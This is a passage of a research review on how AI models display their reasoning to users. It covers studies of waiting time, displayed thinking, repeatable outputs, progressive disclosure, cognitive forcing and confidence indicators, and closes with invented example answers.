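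Auditors, a third audience, needed to trace how the system had used data and arrived at an answer. Naik and colleagues point out that these audiences' needs can conflict. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a user, and a summary written for a user may omit what an auditor needs.

The "catch-22" in the title came from a participant who considered transparency essential if a business was to depend on such a system for years. But people deciding whether to adopt one first want proof that it works, and don't ask how it works until they rely on it. Another participant said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them". Builders therefore have little incentive to provide transparency early, and people ask for it after something has gone wrong.

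The dilemma is less severe if builders separate recording from displaying. A system can keep a complete log from its first day, so that evidence exists when a failure occurs, and show users almost none of it. Naik and colleagues similarly recommend a baseline of transparency from the start with the means to investigate later, but they warn that building it early takes resources a new project may not have.

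The interviews are better evidence of what builders need than of what users need. Several participants assumed that transparency was valuable because it would build trust, but in the experiments displays could raise trust without improving decisions. One team had shown users the model's estimate of its own confidence to help them decide whether to trust a reply. Like the confident closing sentences in Sun and colleagues' experiment, such an estimate helps only if it is accurate.

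### How often people look

Kilpatrick's "very small" share and Cherny's "most people" both imply that few users read displayed reasoning. Both men worked for companies in a position to know, but neither gave a figure, and both were defending decisions to show less. Even if few users read the reasoning, displaying it could still be useful.

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers, 50,000 of them wrong, and users open the reasoning panel for 20,000 answers, or 2%. If 5,000 of those 20,000 answers are wrong, users open the panel for 10% of all wrong answers and only 1.6% of right ones. They rarely open it, but they are much more likely to do so when the answer is wrong. If only 1,000 are wrong, users open the panel for 2% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, so they are no more likely to open it when they need it.

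Detailed logs could distinguish these cases, at least on questions with known answers. They could also record whether people opened the panel before or after acting on an answer, how long they kept it open, and whether they then corrected the assistant. But how often people open a panel depends on its design. They may ignore it because they don't care about the reasoning, haven't noticed the button, or learned nothing from earlier summaries. One developer in the Gemini thread summed up the new summaries as "I am thinking…", and a low opening rate for summaries like that would be weak evidence about the demand for better ones.

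Logs also can't show how reading the panel affects users, since people who open it may already be more careful or more suspicious than those who don't. A company could test this by showing the panel to a random half of its users and comparing how many wrong answers each half went on to use. The forum posts overrepresent people who missed the traces, because others had no reason to write, while the companies' averages have the opposite bias. The posts and the averages can both be accurate if a small group of developers depends on text that nearly everyone else ignores.

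## People who want a fast and repeatable answer

Someone who wants an assistant to "just give the answer" may want to wait less, read less, or get the same answer each time they ask. A change that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

| Change | Waiting | Reading | Same answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the reasoning behind a button | About the same | Less | No effect |
| Turn the thinking off | Less | Less | No guarantee |
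| Always take the model's likeliest word | About the same | The same | More likely |
| Return a stored answer | Almost none | The same | Likely, while the store lasts |

Designers can easily confuse hiding an assistant's thinking with switching it off. If they switch it off in response to complaints about long traces, the answers may become less accurate, when users only wanted less text.

### Waiting and the labour illusion

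People usually prefer faster services, but Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, found an exception. In their first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a mock travel website. Some got results at once. Others waited 10 to 60 seconds, with either a progress bar alone or a progress bar and a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone got the same results. Among those who waited, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar.

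In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and chose one. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

A third experiment suggests that most of the display's benefit comes from offsetting the drop in perceived value that waiting causes. Instant results scored 4.76 for value, compared with 3.82 after a 30-second wait with only a progress bar and 5.13 after the same wait with the running list. The list made up the nearly one-point drop and added about a third of a point. Telling people beforehand which sites the service would search helped less (4.49), so that information alone doesn't explain the list's effect.

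The effect has limits. In the first experiment, ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer. In a fourth experiment, the display clearly raised ratings when the service searched 36 sites but not when it searched three, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Participants had no real trip to book, so they lost little by waiting.

The more important limit for AI assistants is that these ratings measured only appreciation. Every version showed the same best fare, and participants never had to notice a bad one. A display that makes people value an answer more could work just as well when the answer is wrong.

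*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes later experiments in food service, in which customer-reported quality rose by 22.2% when customers and staff could see each other. But part of the benefit came from staff feeling more appreciated, which has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot.

### Delays and displayed thinking in chatbots

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people ask a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. For two of the three groups, a panel showed a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds before the advice. This text stressed empathy for one group and expertise for the other. The researchers generated it separately and used the same prompt for the advice in every group, so the displayed thinking stated good intentions but played no part in producing the advice.

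| | No thinking shown | Empathy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust, 0 to 100 | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Perceived empathy, 0 to 100 | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth, 1 to 7 | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence, 1 to 7 | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Would talk to it again, 1 to 7 | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Compared with no display, the expertise text significantly raised understanding and trust, and the empathy text significantly raised perceived empathy and warmth. Competence and the desire to return did not differ significantly. The result resembles the effect of the placebic explanations described earlier, since the text gave no reason to believe the advice. The text also annoyed some people. One was "irritated because it took too long", and another wanted "simple direct responses".

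Only the groups that saw thinking had the five-second panel, so the pause as well as the words could have affected the ratings. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) varied the pause alone. In that study, 240 people did writing or advice tasks with an assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. They saw a pulsing cursor while they waited, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

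People rated answers that arrived after 2 seconds as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those that arrived after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and as less useful than those that arrived after 9. Trust, workload and the number of questions people asked did not differ measurably. A pause can make an answer seem more thoughtful without raising trust. This makes it more likely that the words, rather than the wait, raised trust in the study by Cox and colleagues, but that is only a guess because the tasks were different.

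Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The wait made the assistant seem more thoughtful, but only five people described using it to plan their next question or reread the instructions.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest effect, from a setting where people chose freely. It analysed compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. From March 2026, if a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer or replay a stored one. Fresh answers appeared as the model wrote them and took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish, while replays took 0.3 seconds.

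Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a vote, excluding ties, by 25.8 percentage points. The researchers also found 265 texts that had received such votes both with and without replay. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

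Gradual text may have looked like more work or been easier to read, and the votes don't show which. Part of the gap between replays and fresh answers came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written. When both answers on the screen were replays, they still received fewer thumbs-up than fresh answers, but the gap was about half as large. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary chatbot, where people see one answer at a time.

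Watching text appear helped an answer, but waiting longer for it did not. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, answers slowed by heavy traffic did no better in the votes. Visitors asked a second question in about 22% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points. Tan and colleagues found no such loss, perhaps because they paid people to finish the tasks, while visitors to compar:IA were free to leave.

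### Letting users skip the thinking

OpenAI's GPT-5 originally used a router, software that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* describes complaints that the router was opaque and unreliable. OpenAI then let people choose a mode themselves.

In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the company's note of 11 December, which announced that it would stop automatically switching free users and subscribers to the low-priced Go plan to reasoning. Their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. But OpenAI did not remove reasoning from free accounts altogether, and by March 2026 it listed a "Thinking" option in a menu for the same users.

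OpenAI may have rolled back the GPT-5 router because users were impatient, because the models were expensive, or both, and the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying a report by WIRED, says the router had reduced the number of daily users, but that claim rests on one unnamed source. Gizmodo's headline gives cost as the reason.

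According to The Decoder, use of reasoning had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures don't measure demand either, because the router made many of the choices.

Paying users kept automatic switching as a setting they could turn off. Since March 2026, their menu has offered "Instant", "Thinking" and "Pro", and since April they have had a control next to the text box for setting the amount of thinking. OpenAI also introduced Fast answers for common factual questions, which users can turn off. When ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready, it responds sooner, without using the user's past chats.

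These controls work best for people who can tell beforehand whether a question is hard. The school trip question in the earlier example looks like simple arithmetic, so someone in a hurry would reasonably choose the fast mode and might end up with one coach too few.

How much accuracy people give up also depends on how long they can wait. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a little thinking improved a model's decisions on 1,200 problems, but more thinking had no detectable further benefit. In another test, the advantage of thinking grew as the deadline lengthened from 2.1 seconds to 60. At 2.1 seconds, neither thinking nor answering without it was worth much more than the fallback. Tests of a second model, Sonnet 5.5, detected neither benefit, so the right amount of thinking probably differs between models.

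### Who skips the reasoning and who uses it

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that pushed people to think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by making them answer first or wait for the recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, and they helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Showing more reasoning may therefore be least helpful to the people who most want to skip it.

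Time pressure should have a similar effect, according to the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the earlier invented example, a right answer earned 100 points and the AI was wrong one time in five, so a check was worthwhile even though it lost the person 10 points.

Suppose a deadline doubles the points lost for each minute spent. Checking now uses up 20 points, and solving the problem uses up 60 instead of 30. Accepting the answer unread is still worth 80 points on average. Checking is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (100 − 60) = 88 points before subtracting the points it uses up, so it is worthwhile only if it uses fewer than 8, down from 14. The limit is lower because a reader who finds an error has less time to fix it. Since checking uses up 20 points, skipping the reasoning is sensible, even for someone who would normally read it.

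Expertise has less predictable effects. On the examination problems, a trace seemed to help people who could not solve a problem and to distract those who could. Experience with chatbots may matter separately from subject knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which delayed replies affected novice and experienced users differently. People may prefer quick answers because they are confident, in a hurry or dislike reading, but only confidence gives them any protection against a wrong answer.

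### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In a step called sampling, software then picks one at random, favouring the more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

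In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

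The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register beside the huge number and disappears.

A company's servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities computed for a user's question. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token, so two answers to the same question can become increasingly different. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same problem in SGLang, another program for running models.

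Thinking Machines fixed it by making the order of additions independent of the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fix. The engineers had not put much work into making it faster, so the delay may shrink. For now, a user may have to choose between the fastest answer and a strictly repeatable one.

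Even this fix guarantees the same answer only if the input, model, software and hardware are all unchanged. Rewording the question, an earlier message in the conversation or an update to the model can change the answer. An assistant that remembers past chats may also give two people different answers by design.

Storing answers avoids recomputing them, but a repeated question can still get a different answer. For each question, the compar:IA website kept up to five recent answers from each model and replayed one at random. It discarded them after 48 hours without use.

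A model that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time. Suppose a model must choose between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 55%. With ordinary sampling, it chooses the right answer 45% of the time, but at temperature 0, with the rounding problem fixed, it always chooses the wrong one.

The fixed setting also removes a useful warning. With sampling, a user who asked twice would get different answers in 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of cases, and would have a reason to check. Matching answers would be less informative, because a model can be consistent but wrong, as GPT-4.1 often was on science questions.

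### How users react to inconsistent answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to this kind of variation. They gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. The benefit was clearest for people who read two passages rather than three.

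A company that judged consistency by customer satisfaction would probably hide the disagreement, even though seeing it helped readers. Contradictions within a single explanation also helped readers in an earlier experiment.

The participants in *One vs. Many* saw the passages together, which made the conflicts easy to find. In ordinary use, someone would see one answer at a time and might discover a different one only by asking again. They would then have to decide whether the difference mattered. "Queens" and "New York City" can describe the same birthplace, but two different doses of a medicine would be a serious conflict. Making every answer identical would remove the harmless differences, but also the conflicts that could have alerted the user to an error.

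## Fitting the display to the user and the task

An interface can adapt the reasoning it shows to the user and the question. It can also put the detail behind a button, make people think before they accept an answer, or replace the deliberation with evidence. Researchers have tested all of these, but they have more often asked users for their opinion of a display than checked whether users caught the AI's mistakes.

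### Answer first, detail on request

Progressive disclosure usually gives an assistant's output three layers: the answer, a sentence or two of reasons, and the full record for anyone who asks. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) developed the idea for AI systems using the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge with the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

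Before using either version, 74 people expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate than the plain gauge. After writing a passage with each, they were evenly split on which they preferred. Trust and NASA-TLX workload did not differ measurably between the two, although 13 people preferred the gauge because they found the colours distracting.

Some people preferred the gauge because it hid how the program worked, which made the program seem more capable than it was. About a quarter of those who chose the gauge thought it took the whole context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same formula, which looked only at individual words.

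In a second study, six of 12 students saw the colours as they wrote. The other six could see them only afterwards, by pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Interviews suggested that people began with a simple theory and looked more closely only when something contradicted it. One student was puzzled to see mostly green (positive) words but a slightly negative rating, then realised that words such as "upset" counted more than others.

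Springer and Whittaker concluded that a display should start simple and let motivated users see more detail. They also suggested that people may benefit from early feedback that hides possible errors. Hiding possible errors may be acceptable in a program that rates moods, but not in an assistant whose answers people act on.

Newer tests give progressive disclosure only modest support. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people a brief or detailed explanation of the data behind an AI system, either all at once or in stages. People preferred the detailed explanation even though it increased their cognitive load. Presenting it in stages did not effectively reduce the load but made people feel they had learned more. Anik's web page on the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), is more favourable and reports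 that detail in stages was no more taxing than a summary. Only about eight people read each version, so neither write-up is strong evidence.

In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), people reviewed AI explanations of possible security flaws in software. In 21 of 24 interviews, they discussed the explanations' structure or content, and they credited the short summary and optional detail for the improvement over another version. The new design affected how easily they could act on a finding, but not how much they trusted it.

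Layering also depends on the designer guessing correctly which information matters most. In *Better Together?* (2024), newcomers to AI explored explanations with several levels of detail, and some said the most important information was in the third level. Several answered the study's questions by intuition instead of looking for the information.

Most people who need a warning will not see it if it is inside a panel that few people open. If 1,000 people receive an answer with a serious gap and 2% open the panel, the warning reaches 20 people. Placing it directly under the answer would display it to all 1,000.

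### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that make people think before they act. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a hasty judgement. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in the effective but unpopular designs described earlier.

One common method is to ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. The explanation did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone had, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to a conflicting recommendation, and the odds of switching fell by about 42% for each additional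 point of confidence. Committing to an answer first may therefore help people resist bad advice, but it could also lead them to reject good advice when they are confident but wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific questions with 214 people. An assistant produced a plan for a writing task and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

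Suppose the plan for a report on product reviews is to collect the one-star reviews and summarise the complaints. A user looking for assumptions might notice that four-star reviews may contain complaints too. A "what if" question might be how the report would change if the assistant grouped the reviews by product.

The assumptions question reduced overreliance the most without increasing cognitive load, but users thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Combining the two questions appeared ineffective or even harmful.

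Frequent interruptions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to accept automated advice. It also cites research on "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can stop paying attention to warnings that appear too often. A question about assumptions therefore makes more sense before someone sends a report to a client than before every routine answer.

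### Evidence in place of deliberation

An interface can show what supports a model's answer instead of how the model deliberated. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one such interface, *PaperTrail*, for researchers. It divides an assistant's answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks both unsupported claims and points from the papers that the answer left out.

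Twenty-six people in research jobs at NASA each edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one and ordinary links to source passages for the other.

| | Source links | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in their edited text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
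| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

PaperTrail made people more wary of the model, but they edited its text no more than before. Lack of time was one likely reason, since the researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task and the software was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The measure of reliance also does not show whether people missed errors. It is roughly the share of the draft's words that a person left unchanged. If someone corrects the size of a Mars crew from 63 to 36 in a draft with 150 counted words, their reliance is 1 − 1/150, or 0.993, close to the 1 they would get for changing nothing. The study did not measure whether the edited texts were more accurate, so PaperTrail may have helped people make a few important corrections.

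Breaking advice down into its parts had a similarly limited effect in the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Across the four displays, each percentage-point rise in how often people followed correct advice came with a drop of about 0.88 points in how often they rejected wrong advice. The drop would be 1 point if a display simply made people agree with everything more often.

Confidence ratings and source labels take less time to read. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

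The screenshots showed either no indicator, a confidence rating, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. The researchers assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence label affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did.

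After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Indicators could still be useful, because people only need clues to whether an answer is right before they know. Their small effects at that earlier stage are a more serious problem. The experiment also couldn't test the main benefit of sources, because participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources.

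In ordinary use, people often never find out whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback after each conversation came to rely on better and worse advisers to different degrees. Among people who received no feedback, reliance did not change over repeated conversations. Users may also struggle to learn from experience whether an assistant's confidence ratings are accurate.

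Users may not know what a confidence rating means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, which would be a reason not to check it again.

### Letting the software adapt

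*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an assistant that changed its display according to how much a person trusted it. Some participants answered school science questions, and others, who were doctors, diagnosed synthetic patients. On each of 30 problems, they gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence rating, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

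Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers tried four ways of correcting these tendencies, two for low trust and two for high trust.

| Change to the display | When it appeared | Result in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the answer may be right | Trust below 5 | Rejection of correct advice fell by 13–31% |
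| Reasons the answer may be wrong | Trust above 8 | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23% |
| "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer | Trust below 5 | No clear benefit |
| A 10-second pause before the final decision | Trust above 8 | Fewer mistakes in accepting or rejecting advice |

Always showing reasons against the answer helped less than showing them only when trust was high, and always showing reasons for it made the doctors less accurate.

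These are the most encouraging results for adaptive displays, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. The comparisons in the table are also not entirely between random groups, because a display could change a person's later trust, and therefore which of their decisions counted as high or low trust. A larger obstacle to using these displays is that the software relied on people reporting their trust after every problem, which someone who wants quick answers is unlikely to put up with. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not do so accurately.

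An assistant could instead adapt its display to its own confidence. *Less or More* (2025) tested this with 44 people who received AI recommendations on very small devices. Short, structured explanations saved time and reduced cognitive load. But the explanations improved trust and satisfaction less when their display depended on the AI's confidence than when they always appeared. The smaller gain in trust is a drawback only if the extra trust was deserved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes another rule, under which the system explains alternative answers when its confidence is low and only its top answer when its confidence is high.

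The best display may also depend on what the user knows. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they could solve an examination problem had a false trust rate of 21.4% with a reasoning summary and 33.3% with the full trace. People who were neither sure of the method nor completely lost did better with the trace, judging 61.7% of answers correctly, compared with 51.8% with the summary. An assistant could ask users whether they know how to solve a problem before choosing a display, but this evidence comes from small, self-selected groups.

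For systems with several agents, Lee and Lee suggest showing whether the agents share sources. They also suggest that the interface could prompt the user to reflect briefly, or delay showing that the agents agree, if the agents converge quickly or the user's confidence rises fast. They have not tested these suggestions.

### The risk of following preferences

Adapting the display to what users want could entrench poor checking. An interface that stops offering the reasoning to users who never open it would make that bad habit permanent.

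People can also prefer more control than helps them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. People could get help from an AI that suggested trades (the adviser), one that commented on their own proposals, or one that traded for them (the delegate). The adviser was the favourite of 44% and the delegate of only 19%, yet groups gained significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. People often changed or ignored the adviser's proposals, which were better than their own. Making them scrutinise its advice more might have reduced their gains further.

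A reasonable compromise is to let users choose how much reasoning they see, but always tell them about two things:

- a disagreement that remains unresolved and affects the answer
- missing information that could change the answer

Users can't discover either from a short answer, and even the full reasoning may not help them notice what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looking for flaws in a model's displayed reasoning seldom detected omissions, perhaps because they filled in the missing steps themselves.

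Some evidence suggests that users would accept such notices. When agents ended in deadlock, participants in Masłowski and Chudziak's study trusted a report that described the deadlock more than one that contained a made-up compromise. But none of the studies above tested the rule as a whole, and constant warnings could lose their effect. Unlike a standing reminder that AI can make mistakes, the notice should therefore appear only when the disagreement or missing fact could change what the user does, and it should describe that disagreement or fact.

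### Three brief answers

How much detail must be visible also depends on the stakes. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when an assistant was not confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday information. In each invented case below, the user has asked for a brief answer.

The first user asks how many litres there are in 10 gallons:

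> 10 US gallons = 37.9 litres. (10 UK gallons = 45.5 litres.)

This answer needs no reasoning panel or confidence rating. It gives two figures because a UK gallon is about 20% larger than a US gallon and the user didn't say which they meant. If the assistant knows which gallon the user means, it can give just that figure.

The second user uploads a cleaning contract on 1 March and asks whether they can end it by the end of the month:

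> No. If you give written notice today, the contract ends on 30 April.
>
> Clause 14: "Either party may end this agreement by giving 60 days' written notice."
>
> Missing: Schedule B, which may change the notice period.
>
> [Show full reasoning]

The user can compare the answer with the clause in a few seconds. The line about Schedule B has to be visible because checking clause 14 would not reveal what the schedule says. Before the user sends a notice, the assistant could also ask whether anyone has amended the contract, because the answer assumes that nobody has.

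The third user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. Two agents consider an occasional dose acceptable, while a third objects:

> Ask a pharmacist before taking it.
>
> The agents disagreed about whether an occasional dose is safe. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some blood-pressure tablets, harm the kidneys.
>
> Missing: which tablets you take, and whether you have kidney disease.
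>
> [Show sources] [Show discussion]

The display still begins with one clear recommendation, so the user doesn't have to follow the debate to know what to do next. It leaves out the two-to-one vote because the agents may be copies of one model, and because the user's medication and kidney health matter more than how many agents agreed.

Researchers have tested some ingredients of these displays, but only in other settings.

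| Part of the display | What researchers have tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning for the conversion | Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a simple confidence label was enough for straightforward questions | Users lose nothing if the label goes too |
| Both kinds of gallon | No direct test | Users will notice which figure applies to them |
| The quoted clause | Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment | A quotation works as well for contracts |
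| The missing schedule | PaperTrail marked omissions and lowered trust, but people edited no more | One specific line will make users look for the schedule |
| The agents' disagreement | In Warren and colleagues' experiment, low-confidence indicators, some of which mentioned disagreement among sources, slightly lowered the perceived accuracy of right and wrong answers alike | Giving the reason for the disagreement will help users decide |
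| No vote count | Tsuchiya and Baba found that people followed unanimous panels more than split ones | Hiding the count will make users consider the objection |
| Detail behind buttons | People reviewing security flaws credited optional depth | The users who need the detail will open it |

An experiment could test the warnings by giving people brief answers with and without them and recording what they do next. For the contract, it should record whether people look for Schedule B before they send the notice. It should also include complete answers with needless warnings, to find out how soon people start ignoring them.
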